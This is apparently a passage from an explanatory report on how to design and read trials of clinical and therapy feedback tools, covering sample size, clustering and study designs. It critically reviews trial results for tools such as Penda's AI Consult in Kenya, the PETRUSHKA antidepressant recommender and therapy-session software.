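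The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between groups, so small effects take many more patients to detect. Detecting a fall in the outcome rate from 2.0% to 1.0% would take about 2,300 patients per group, and a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000. The antibiotic protocol aimed to reduce prescribing from 40% to 25% and needed only 150 per group before allowing for clustering.

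Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That was an optimistic target for a tool that gives advice, since some patients get worse whatever the clinician does. The failure rate in the comparison group was 2.0%, as they had assumed, but with about 4,700 patients in each group and the researchers' own allowance for clustering, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%.

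### Patients of the same clinician

The formula assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others. In a cluster-randomised trial this isn't true, because a good clinician's patients will all tend to do well. Another patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a new clinician.

The intra-cluster correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures how alike one clinician's patients are. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. At 0, a clinician's patients are no more alike than any others. At 1, they all have the same result, so 91 patients would be worth no more than one. Researchers multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

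design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, which was about 91 in the Kenyan trial. With an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9. This raises the required sample size from 10,800 to about 20,500 patients per group.

Recruiting for longer from the same clinicians helps less and less, because the number of patients per clinician (m) rises, which increases the design effect. The table shows the sample size each group would need to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with an ICC of 0.01.

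| Patients per clinician | Design effect | Patients per group | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | about 12,900 | 643 |
| 91 | 1.90 | about 20,500 | 226 |
| 400 | 4.99 | about 53,900 | 135 |

If the ICC is 0.01, a group of 52 clinicians provides no more statistical information than 5,200 independent patients (52 ÷ 0.01), however many patients each clinician sees. At that ICC, a trial with Penda's 103 clinicians could not reach 80% power for this effect even if it ran for ten years. It would need at least 108 clinicians in each group, and in practice many more.

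A small change in the ICC therefore matters a lot, and researchers have to guess it in advance. Stuart, Becque and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, calculated it for 55 outcomes from 17 primary-care trials. The median was 0.016, and a quarter of the values were 0.03 or higher. At 0.03, the design effect for 91 patients per clinician is 3.7. Adjusting for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial lowered the median ICC to 0.011. These figures are for patients of the same practice and may be a poor guide to patients of the same therapist.

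Trials that ignore clustering produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, so they are more likely to find effects that aren't there. Stuart and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials published in the *BMJ* in 2002 that randomised individual patients. Of these, 38 still had some form of clustering, and only four of those accounted for it correctly.

The design effect also helps determine when to randomise clinicians instead of patients. If patients on usual care get half of the tool's benefit through contamination, the difference between the groups halves, and a trial that randomises patients needs four times as many of them. With a design effect of 1.9, randomising clinicians needs fewer patients once more than about 27% of the benefit leaks to the comparison group. It also gives a more accurate estimate of the tool's effect, because adding patients to a contaminated trial makes the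 estimate more precise but still too low.

### Choosing a primary outcome

The primary outcome is the result researchers name in advance as the main test of the tool. For a tool that recommends antidepressants, a depression score is the obvious choice. AI Consult gives feedback on coughs, rashes, injuries and high blood pressure, so a measure for any one disease would cover only some patients. Agweyu and colleagues consider the right outcome for such a general-purpose tool an open question.

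The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Two physicians then judged each event, also without knowing the patient's group.

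Combining several events covers every condition and gives researchers more events to count. But it gives a death the same weight as a return visit, and a good tool could make one of the events more common. If AI Consult prompted clinicians to tell parents to bring a child back when a fever lasted two more days, more children might return with unresolved symptoms, which would count against the tool. Researchers should therefore also report each type of event separately.

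Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to misread, but they are rare in primary care. If 0.4% of patients die or go into hospital, about the rate in the Kenyan trial's comparison group, detecting a fall to 0.3% takes about 55,000 patients per group before any allowance for clustering. Simulations done after the Kenyan trial suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, and the researchers decided not to extend it. Deaths are more common in hospitals, but trials there are still large. One trial of a warning system, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, included about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units and compared death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%.

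A trial that compares symptom scores needs far fewer patients than one that counts how many patients get worse, because every patient's score adds information. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² patients. Older feedback systems had an average effect of 0.15, which would take about 700 patients per group to detect, or about 1,230 if each therapist treats 20 patients and the intraclass correlation is 0.04. Trials of a general-purpose tool have no common symptom scale, although researchers could ask every patient how many days it took to get back to normal activities.

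A trial can also need fewer patients if it studies only those the tool might help. In a hypothetical example, a tool raises an alert for one patient in five. Of these patients, 5% have a treatment failure, and the alert reduces this by a quarter, to 3.75%. Among the other patients, 1.25% have a treatment failure with or without the tool. The overall rate therefore falls only from 2.0% to 1.75%, and a trial of all patients would need about 46,000 per group to detect the difference. A trial that followed only patients with alerts would need about 4,200 per group, though it would have to screen about 21,000 per group to find them.

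Limiting the analysis to patients who had an alert requires running the tool silently in the comparison group, as Penda did in 2025, to find the patients who would have had one. The alerts also have to be comparable between the two groups. Clinicians who have worked with the tool for a month may write fuller notes, and so set off alerts for different patients than they did before. Using only the first alert of a visit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

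Process measures, such as the quality of notes or prescriptions, are popular because they change more easily than patients' health. They can improve when care doesn't, as the rating of written records shows. They also reduce the required sample size by less than they seem to, because clinicians differ more in their habits than in their patients' results. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that a quarter of the intracluster correlation coefficients (ICCs) for process measures in maternity care were 0.33 or higher. With 20 patients per cluster, an ICC of 0.33 gives a design effect of 7.3.

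Researchers should also name any subgroups in advance. If they test 20 subgroups and the tool has no effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect, assuming the tests are independent. Agweyu and colleagues named three comparisons beforehand, by age group, type of condition and time of the visit. Even planned comparisons usually have low statistical power, because showing that a tool works in one half of the patients and not in the other takes about four times as many patients as showing an effect of the same size in everyone.

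Patients who are not on track are the most important subgroup for therapy feedback, but they are hard to compare fairly because they fall off track during treatment, and the tool may already have influenced which patients do. It is safer to compare patients from their first warning, whether or not it was shown, and to report how many in each group triggered one.

### The effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it

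An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool, so it measures the effect of offering it. In an invented example, researchers randomise 2,000 clients and offer half of them a tool, which 40% of that half use. In the group offered the tool, 53% of clients improve, compared with 50% in the other group, a gain of 3 percentage points.

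If the tool affects only the 40% of people who use it, a 3-point average gain across everyone requires an average gain of 3 ÷ 0.40, or 7.5 points, among users.

| Invented example | Offered the tool | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% who use it when offered | 65% improve | 57.5% improve |
| The 60% who don't | 45% improve | 45% improve |
| Everyone | 53% improve | 50% improve |

The researchers can observe all three figures in the middle column but only the 50% in the right-hand column, because nobody knows which of those clients would have used the tool. But the two groups are alike on average, so the clients in the right-hand column who would have ignored the tool should also improve 45% of the time. The remaining 40% of clients must then have improved 57.5% of the time to give an overall rate of 50%.

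Comparing the users with the non-users in their own group would give an estimated effect of 20 points, and comparing them with everyone in the other group would give 15. Both estimates are too high because, as in the consent example, the people who chose to use the tool would have done better even without it.

The calculation is valid only if the offer is random and has no effect on people who don't use the tool, and if the comparison group has no access to the tool. If 5% of the comparison group used the tool anyway, the researchers would divide by 35% instead of 40% and get 8.6 points. That estimate would also require that nobody uses the tool only when it isn't offered.

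The second assumption is often doubtful for tools used by clinicians. A clinician who ignores most alerts may still write more careful notes because of them, and the service may have coached everyone in the group. Some of the 3 points would then come from non-users, and the estimate of 7.5 would be too high. The estimate is more reliable for an app that does nothing until the patient opens it.

Dividing the 3-point difference by uptake gives an estimate of 7.5 points for users, but it adds no evidence. With 1,000 clients per group and no clustering, the confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 for the 3 points and from about −3.5 to 18.5 for the 7.5 points, so both include zero. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool should look at the 3 points, because that is what the service would get if uptake stayed the same. The 7.5 points are more useful for deciding whether to try to raise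 uptake, but they describe people who chose to use the tool, and reluctant users might gain less.

Low uptake also means a trial needs many more clients. Detecting a rise from 50% to 57.5% takes about 700 clients per group, but detecting a rise from 50% to 53% takes about 4,400. A team that expects 40% uptake may save money by improving the tool's design before starting the trial.

### Before-and-after studies

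Many services introduce a tool everywhere at once and compare patients before and after. Thomas Nahass and colleagues did this at 11 hospitals of the American group RWJBarnabas Health, in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, they evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index, which uses patients' records to estimate, every 15 minutes, their risk of getting seriously worse. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, the software notifies the hospital's rapid response team, critical-care specialists who go to the bedside.

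Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the threshold is a score of 60 and that the notification goes to the team's mobile devices. The software doesn't send a notification if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the last six hours.

The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. Rapid response teams attended 25.3% of high-risk stays before and 37.5% after, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the notifications caused the fall in deaths, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that.

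One reason is that the mix of patients may have changed. The odds of death fell by about 24% before adjustment, but about a quarter of that apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for recorded risk. Patients in the later period were probably less ill to begin with, and they may also have differed in ways the records don't show.

The group of "high-risk" patients can also change, because it depends on a score the software calculates from staff records. If training makes nurses record vital signs more often, more patients with brief, harmless spikes could cross the threshold. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before, and the new system adds 331 milder cases of whom 17 die, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% without saving anyone. Adjusting for risk would correct some of this, but it would be better to check whether deaths fell among all admitted patients,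 including those who never reached the threshold. Counting deaths within 30 days would also help, because a visit from the team can lead to a conversation about going home or to a hospice, and the patient then dies outside the hospital.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, the teams attended about 12 more than before, and there were 4.5 fewer deaths, or about 3.3 fewer based on the adjusted odds. If the extra visits explained even the smaller reduction, about one in four would have prevented a death, which is a very high success rate. The alerts may also have brought the teams earlier to patients they would have seen anyway, so some real benefit is plausible. But the hospitals also trained staff and introduced alerts in the record as part of the same programme, and the researchers credit the combination. Even if the whole reduction in deaths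 is real, another hospital can't assume it would get the same result just by switching on the notifications.

Death rates may also have been changing before the launch. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* covers about 156,000 patients before and after a hospital created such a team, without any AI. A simple comparison gave 139 fewer deaths than expected. Adjusting for the trend over the previous three years raised the estimate to 264, because deaths had been increasing. If deaths had been falling, the same adjustment would have lowered the estimate. A service with only one mortality figure from before the launch can't make this adjustment.

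RWJBarnabas piloted its system at one hospital and then quickly extended it to the other ten. Drawing lots for the order of those ten would have added little delay, although Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, consider conventional randomised trials too slow and rigid for AI tools that keep changing. The resulting stepped-wedge trial, despite its weaknesses, would have been much better evidence than a before-and-after study.

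### Comparisons without randomisation

When randomising is impossible, researchers can match each site that has the tool with a similar site that doesn't. Comparing how much each has changed is better than comparing only their latest results. If the share of patients who improve rises from 40% to 46% at clinics with the tool and from 41% to 45% at matched clinics, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, not the 6 a before-and-after study would report. This assumes that both sets of clinics would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Clinics that volunteer for a new tool may have keener managers who are also improving other things, and matching on size and patients' age won't remove that difference.

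Another way to make a fair comparison is a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just below and just above a threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design to evaluate the same Epic index at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 sent an alert that prompted the patient's nurse and physician to meet and go through a checklist. A patient who scores 64 is about as ill as one who scores 66, but only the second sets off the alert. If outcomes jump at 65, the alert is the likely reason.

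The Stanford researchers found significantly fewer escalations of care, and no jump at the threshold in the patient characteristics they had measured. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, since general improvements at the hospital would affect patients on both sides of the threshold equally. But it applies only to patients who score near 65, and we can learn little from it about someone who scores 90. Escalations also depend partly on staff decisions, so if the nurse and physician dealt with a problem at their meeting and didn't call the rapid response team, escalations could fall without any change in deaths.

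## What trials have found about patient outcomes

Few randomised trials have tested whether machine-learning feedback tools improve patients' health. The two largest, both of tools that warn or advise clinicians, found no clear benefit. Two trials of recommenders, which clinicians used when choosing a treatment, had better results, though both may have other explanations. The other trials are small or have no published results.

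### Warnings for online therapists

In 2022, Hisler and colleagues randomly assigned practitioners in the Berkshire online-therapy service either to see predictions of their clients' progress or to work as usual. The main results cover 51 practitioners (26 with the tool and 25 without) and their 2,394 clients. The predictions came from a neural network trained on data from 45,876 earlier clients. On stored data, it correctly predicted whether a client would reliably improve about 84% of the time.

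Only 1,034 of the 2,394 clients were eligible for a prediction. The rest started with scores that were too low or hadn't completed three questionnaires. Among the 1,034, PHQ-9 scores fell by about half a point a week in both groups, from a little over 13 to between 9 and 10 after eight weeks. The estimated effect of the tool was an extra fall of 0.03 points a week, or about a quarter of a point over the course, which chance could easily explain. Anxiety scores showed no difference either.

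The researchers calculated that they could have detected an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 0.9 points on the PHQ-9. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a much larger benefit, but it could have missed an effect as small as the average for older feedback systems (about 0.15).

The hopeful result is that clients whose first prediction was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to improve were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the PHQ-9 if their practitioner had the tool. In theory, this is the group that feedback should help. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the network sorted clients into the two groups before practitioners had seen a prediction, so the tool can't have influenced who was in which group.

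The subgroup result is still weak evidence. The researchers looked for a subgroup effect on four clinical measures (depression scores, anxiety scores and reliable improvement on each) and found one on a single measure, with a p-value of 0.03. If the tool did nothing, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. These four measures overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but the researchers also ran the same test on five measures of how much clients used the programme, which added more chances of a false positive.

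Another limitation is that the test measured the difference between the tool's effect on clients predicted to struggle and its effect on clients predicted to improve, which is slightly different from a benefit. In the researchers' model, the first effect was slightly positive and the second was slightly negative by about the same amount, so about half of the "significant" difference came from clients who did a little worse when their practitioner had the tool.

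Clients of practitioners with the tool used the online programme more. On average they visited about 11 more pages and completed about 14 more activities, although they didn't spend significantly more time on it. More use could be an early sign of benefit, but extra reading can't explain the better PHQ-9 results among clients predicted to struggle. They viewed only 3 more pages, while clients predicted to improve viewed 25 more.

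Practitioners liked the tool and wanted to keep it. They tended to agree that its predictions confirmed their own assessments, which suggests it told them little they didn't know. The tool flagged 62% of the clients in its group, so a flag did little to help them decide who needed attention most. Most of the researchers worked for Amwell, which owns the therapy programme. They reported the lack of an overall effect plainly, but their conclusion that the tool was "useful and beneficial for therapists" relies on the practitioners' own opinions.

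### Advice during clinic visits in Kenya

Agweyu and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, which tested Penda Health's tool AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers and included 9,347 of them in the analysis.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The raw odds ratio is therefore about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers got 0.77, in favour of the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

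The two figures can show opposite effects because the clinics were unevenly split between the groups. In the invented example below, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but most patients in the tool group go to the clinic where failures are common.

| Invented example | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 105 of 3,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
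| Clinic with few failures | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) | 28 of 3,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 114 of 5,000 (2.3%) | 88 of 5,000 (1.8%) |

Differences between clinicians can have the same effect. If a few clinicians in the tool group had many failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, the statistical model would attribute some of those failures to the clinicians rather than the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues don't say which of these caused the reversal, but the adjustment was large. If the tool really cut the odds of failure by 23%, its group would have had a failure rate of about 2.8% without it, compared with 2.0% in the other group. Chance could produce such a gap when the clinics are so unevenly split, and the adjusted figure is still the better estimate. But a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model being right. Adjusting further for factors including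 patients' age, sex and diagnosis gave an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03.

The result is better described as inconclusive than negative. The researchers estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is right in absolute terms because only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a failure to begin with. But the interval also includes a 45% reduction in the odds of failure, close to the halving the trial was designed to detect.

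#### Better notes, similar treatment

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But as in Penda's own 2025 study, the physicians judged only what clinicians wrote.

Other measures in this trial help show whether care changed. Among patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more, 76% in the tool group and 79% in the comparison group got antibiotics. Among adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% and 24% respectively started treatment. Among young children assessed for malnutrition, clinicians referred 34% in the tool group and 29% in the comparison group to a nutritionist. Chance could explain all three differences. Clinicians in the tool group also classified fewer people as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). The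 researchers think this may be because the tool recognised people who already had it.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial that found better notes and written plans, but little sign that patients got different treatment. The title therefore overstates the result.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which AI Consult raises for its most serious concerns.

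| Review of 1,000 red alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Advice unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician didn't follow it | 232 |

The advice was mostly good, but clinicians fully followed about a fifth of it. The physicians who reviewed the records thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 of 1,000 cases. They found fault with just 42 of the alerts, so most of the other 716 decisions were presumably failures to act on good advice. However, clinicians may have had reasons that weren't in the records, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

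#### Safety, cost and limits

The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Among the patients in the analysis, 14 in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital. The confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to a 94% increase. The trial found no sign of serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms, and the tool gave 11 unsafe alerts.

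Patients, who never saw the tool, were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median score of 4 out of 5 among the 826 who answered a survey. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, whereas visits in Penda's 2025 study were over three minutes longer with the tool.

Running the LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, or $8 for each failure avoided if the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the tool group. It is too early to say that the tool saves money, because the researchers chose the comparison of antibiotic spending after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining the record system.

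The main result includes 9,347 of the 10,591 patients who consented. Most of the others had seen more than one clinician or one who wasn't in the trial. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the comparison group. Each group had only about 100 failures, so even 15 failures among these missing patients could noticeably change the result.

Penda is a private, urban network that already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so results could differ in a rural public clinic. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool but had no role in the trial. The tool used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model might give better advice, but the physicians already approved of 92% of the alerts, and better advice wouldn't by itself make clinicians act on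 it.

### Choosing an antidepressant

The PETRUSHKA trial had a clearer result. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, reports on 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The trial randomly assigned 271 of them to choose a drug with their clinician using the tool, and 269 to usual care.

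The main outcome was whether people had stopped the prescribed drug for any reason within eight weeks. In the tool group, 41 of 241 had stopped (17%), compared with 69 of 252 in usual care (27%). After adjustment, the risk of stopping was 38% lower in the tool group (95% confidence interval 12% to 56%). For about every ten people who used the tool, one more would stay on the drug. In the tool group, 9% stopped because of side effects, compared with 16% in usual care.

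At eight weeks, symptoms were about the same in both groups. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 depression score was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without it, an adjusted difference of 1.9 points (interval 0.8 to 3.1). Anxiety scores were 4.6 with the tool and 5.8 without it. The difference in depression is about 0.3 standard deviations, twice the average effect of older feedback systems. A delayed benefit is plausible, since people who stay on a drug that suits them could gain more over time.

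Only 129 people in each group had a PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks, so more than half of the scores were missing, which is a serious problem for the symptom results. If the tool made no difference to the people with missing scores, the average benefit across everyone would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.9. For the benefit to disappear completely, people with missing scores in the tool group would need to have scored about 1.8 points worse than those in usual care. That is unlikely but possible, because people who feel worse may be less likely to return a questionnaire, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people.

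The other problem is that patients weren't blinded. They knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, and they rated their own symptoms. Someone who believes a computer has found the right drug for them may feel more hopeful and give better scores. Assessors who didn't know which group each patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). This is a good reason to doubt the size of the improvement that patients reported, although the assessors' comparison probably had missing data too.

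The result for stopping treatment is stronger, because researchers had this outcome for 493 of the 520 eligible patients. Expectations could still have influenced it, since a patient who helped to choose a drug may put up with a dry mouth for longer than one whose doctor chose the drug.

The tool changed what doctors prescribed. In usual care, 52% of patients got sertraline. In the tool group, the most common drugs were mirtazapine (29%), escitalopram (28%) and vortioxetine (24%).

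It is less clear whether the predictions caused the benefit. Before ranking the drugs, the software asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid, a step that patients in usual care didn't go through. Asking that question and then choosing a drug from a printed table of side effects might work just as well. ConsultantLive quotes Cipriani as saying that a double-blind trial now being designed should show whether the benefit comes from shared decision-making, asking patients for their preferences, or both.

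Reports of the trial also suggest that the tool works better in primary care than with psychiatrists. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), 36 of 226 primary care patients stopped treatment when the tool was used, compared with 66 of 234 when it wasn't, but the difference among psychiatrists' patients wasn't significant. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists already know more of the available drugs. Gregory Simon of Kaiser Permanente, who wrote the journal's editorial, adds that psychiatrists' patients may be more motivated to continue.

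Both ideas are reasonable, but subtracting the primary-care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients who saw psychiatrists. Five of the 15 with the tool stopped, as did 3 of the 18 without it. That is too few patients to tell whether the tool works for psychiatrists.

### Choosing how intensive therapy should be

In *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) reported a benefit from a machine-learning recommender in four NHS talking-therapy services in northern England. More than four years later, the University of Oxford nevertheless called PETRUSHKA the first mental-health prediction tool shown to be effective.

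These services normally use stepped care. Most patients start with up to eight half-hour sessions of guided self-help and move up to as many as 20 one-hour sessions of psychotherapy if they need more. The researchers' software estimated each patient's chance of recovery from symptom scores, personality traits, employment status, ethnicity and other information. It recommended psychotherapy straight away for patients with a poor outlook and for those with conditions for which guidelines recommend only psychotherapy. Everyone else started with self-help.

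Thirty clinicians took part, 15 in each group. They assessed 951 patients but didn't treat them, so the tool could only affect which therapy patients got. The main analysis covered the 802 patients who had clinically significant depression at the start. Of these, 52.3% recovered from depression with the tool and 45.1% with stepped care (odds ratio 1.40, interval 1.04 to 1.87). Recovery meant that a patient's PHQ-9 score fell by at least 6 points and ended below 10. Recovery from anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

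Clinicians followed the software's recommendation for 90% of patients. In the comparison group, 63% of decisions matched what the software would have recommended, so the tool probably changed the decision for about a quarter of patients. It also increased the share of patients who got intensive therapy to 57%, compared with 29% under stepped care.

The extra therapy could explain the result even if the predictions were inaccurate. Delgadillo and colleagues expected patients with a poor outlook to gain most, but the gain among these patients could be due to chance (39% recovered, compared with 34%). Only patients with a better outlook gained significantly (58% compared with 48%), and the software was supposed to start most of them on self-help.

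Many of those patients still got psychotherapy, because they had one of the listed conditions or moved up later. In the tool group, at least 41% of patients with a better outlook had intensive therapy, compared with at most 35% of similar patients in stepped care, based on the published totals. A fairer test of the software would give both groups the same number of psychotherapy places and let clinicians allocate them in one group and the software in the other.

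If the extra psychotherapy accounts for the whole gain, about one in four of the additional patients who received it recovered because of it. That is a high success rate, but it may be possible when the alternative is a few half-hour sessions.

The trial's confidence interval may also be too narrow. The researchers treated patients as independent after a test found no significant correlation between the results of patients who had the same assessor (p = 0.11). With 30 clinicians, such a test can easily miss a small correlation, and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02 would widen the interval enough to include no effect. The correlation may well be lower than that, since the assessors didn't treat the patients.

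The clinicians also knew which group they were in when they recruited patients. Clinicians with the tool recruited 583 patients, and those without it recruited 368. Patients in the tool group were more severely depressed and more often unemployed. The researchers adjusted for depression at the start, but groups that differ this much may also differ in ways nobody measured.

HMP Global Learning Network reports an extra cost of £104.50 per patient. Dividing by the 7-point gain gives about £1,450 for each additional recovery. A service would also need nearly twice as many places in intensive therapy. Services without the staff to provide them would have longer waiting lists, which this trial didn't test.

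### Feedback from recorded sessions

Companies have also built software that analyzes therapy sessions, scores the therapist's technique and drafts notes. There is much less evidence that this helps patients.

*Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* reports a 2023 trial of one such product, made by Eleos Health, at a clinic in Missouri. The trial had 47 patients, 23 whose therapists had the software and 24 in usual care. Over two months, the software group attended 5.2 sessions on average and the usual-care group attended 3.1. Depression scores fell by 34% in the software group and 20% in usual care, and anxiety scores fell by 29% and 8%, respectively.

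The paper concludes that therapy with the software was more effective, but it found no significant difference between the two groups in how depression or anxiety symptoms changed. Only 16 patients in each group provided outcome data. The "large" effects in the abstract compare patients with their own earlier scores, not with the other group, and their confidence intervals include zero. After one month, the average depression score was lower in the usual care group (5.9) than in the software group (7.8).

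The trial's design is a bigger problem than its size. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* states that therapists could choose which group to join. The six who chose the software may have been keener or better organised, and that alone could have led their clients to attend more sessions. Two of the researchers worked for Eleos.

Therapists with the software finished their notes sooner, after 14 hours on average instead of 69. A clinic could reasonably buy the product for that reason, as long as nobody tells patients that it will make their therapy work better.

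*Improving Community-Based Care for Adolescents with ADHD* (2025) reports a less favorable effect. In this trial, 23 therapists at three community agencies treated 51 adolescents with a therapy that includes motivational interviewing, a way of talking that helps people find their own reasons to change. Besides ordinary training and supervision, some therapists had a digital dashboard and AI-generated feedback on their motivational interviewing. The trial planned to enroll 72 adolescents, according to Veeva, which republishes trial registrations.

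Therapists with the AI feedback delivered the treatment more efficiently, and their clients attended fewer appointments. But their motivational interviewing declined over time compared with the other therapists', even though the software gave feedback on that skill. In focus groups, therapists said the package made them task-oriented, so they put efficiency ahead of their relationship with the client. The trial was small, and it tested the dashboard and the feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers left the effect on the adolescents' mental health to a larger trial.

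The Eleos paper treated more sessions as a success, while the ADHD paper described fewer appointments as efficiency. Either change could be good or bad for patients, so attendance is a poor substitute for measuring whether they got better.

A larger trial of Lyssn's software, the stepped-wedge study at community clinics in Philadelphia, should be more informative but has no published results yet. The trial-listing website CenterWatch marks it as completed with 449 participants, although the original plan was for at least 1,875 clients. According to Syfrah, the last visit for the main outcomes was in October 2025, and the only publication listed is the 2022 protocol.

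The entry names eight primary outcomes. Four are therapists' and supervisors' opinions of the software, and one is a skill score that the software itself produces. Only three concern clients: depression, anxiety and dropout. With eight outcomes, at least one could easily appear significant by chance, so readers should look first at the three client outcomes.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Patients analysed | What differed with the tool | Effect on patients | Main doubt |
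|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisler and colleagues | 1,034 | More pages and activities in the programme | None overall | Gain in one subgroup on one measure |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,347 | Better-rated notes, similar prescribing | Unclear: 5 fewer failures per 1,000 (13 fewer to 1 more) | Too few failures to detect a modest benefit |
| Cipriani and colleagues | 493 | Different drugs | 17% stopped treatment, against 27%; lower self-rated symptoms at 24 weeks | Patients knew their group, and about half of the later scores were missing |
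| Delgadillo and colleagues | 802 | Twice as many patients in intensive therapy | 52% recovered from depression, against 45% | Extra therapy may explain it |
| Eleos trial | 32 | More sessions, faster notes | No significant difference in symptoms | Therapists chose their group |
| ADHD trial | 51 | Fewer appointments, declining interviewing skill | Not yet tested | Very small |
| LyssnCBT trial | 449 enrolled | No results yet | No results yet | Far fewer clients than planned |

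The results may have been disappointing because existing care was already good, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest for Penda, which had audits and peer review. This doesn't fit well with the 2025 study at the same clinics, where physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. It also doesn't fit the study in Nigeria, where most of the health workers' plans contained errors and the LLM's advice barely reduced them. In Berkshire, clients' average PHQ-9 score after eight weeks was still 9 or more, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

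Rare events explain the uncertainty in Kenya better. The University of Birmingham quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that many primary-care conditions get better on their own, so better reasoning may make only a small difference to outcomes. The trial's results support this. Over half of visits included a treatment error but only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most errors did no harm that showed up within two weeks. Some may do harm later, as untreated high blood pressure can, and a 14-day trial would miss that. But rare events can't explain the Berkshire result, because every client there had a symptom score that could go up or down.

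Low use is another possible explanation. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts in the review, while clinicians in Delgadillo and colleagues' trial followed 90% of the recommendations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because accepting one recommendation at the end of an assessment is easier than changing a plan halfway through a busy clinic. Use also depends on whether the advice is worth following. In Berkshire, Hisler and colleagues asked practitioners what they thought of the predictions but didn't report how often practitioners looked at them, so low use may have contributed there too.

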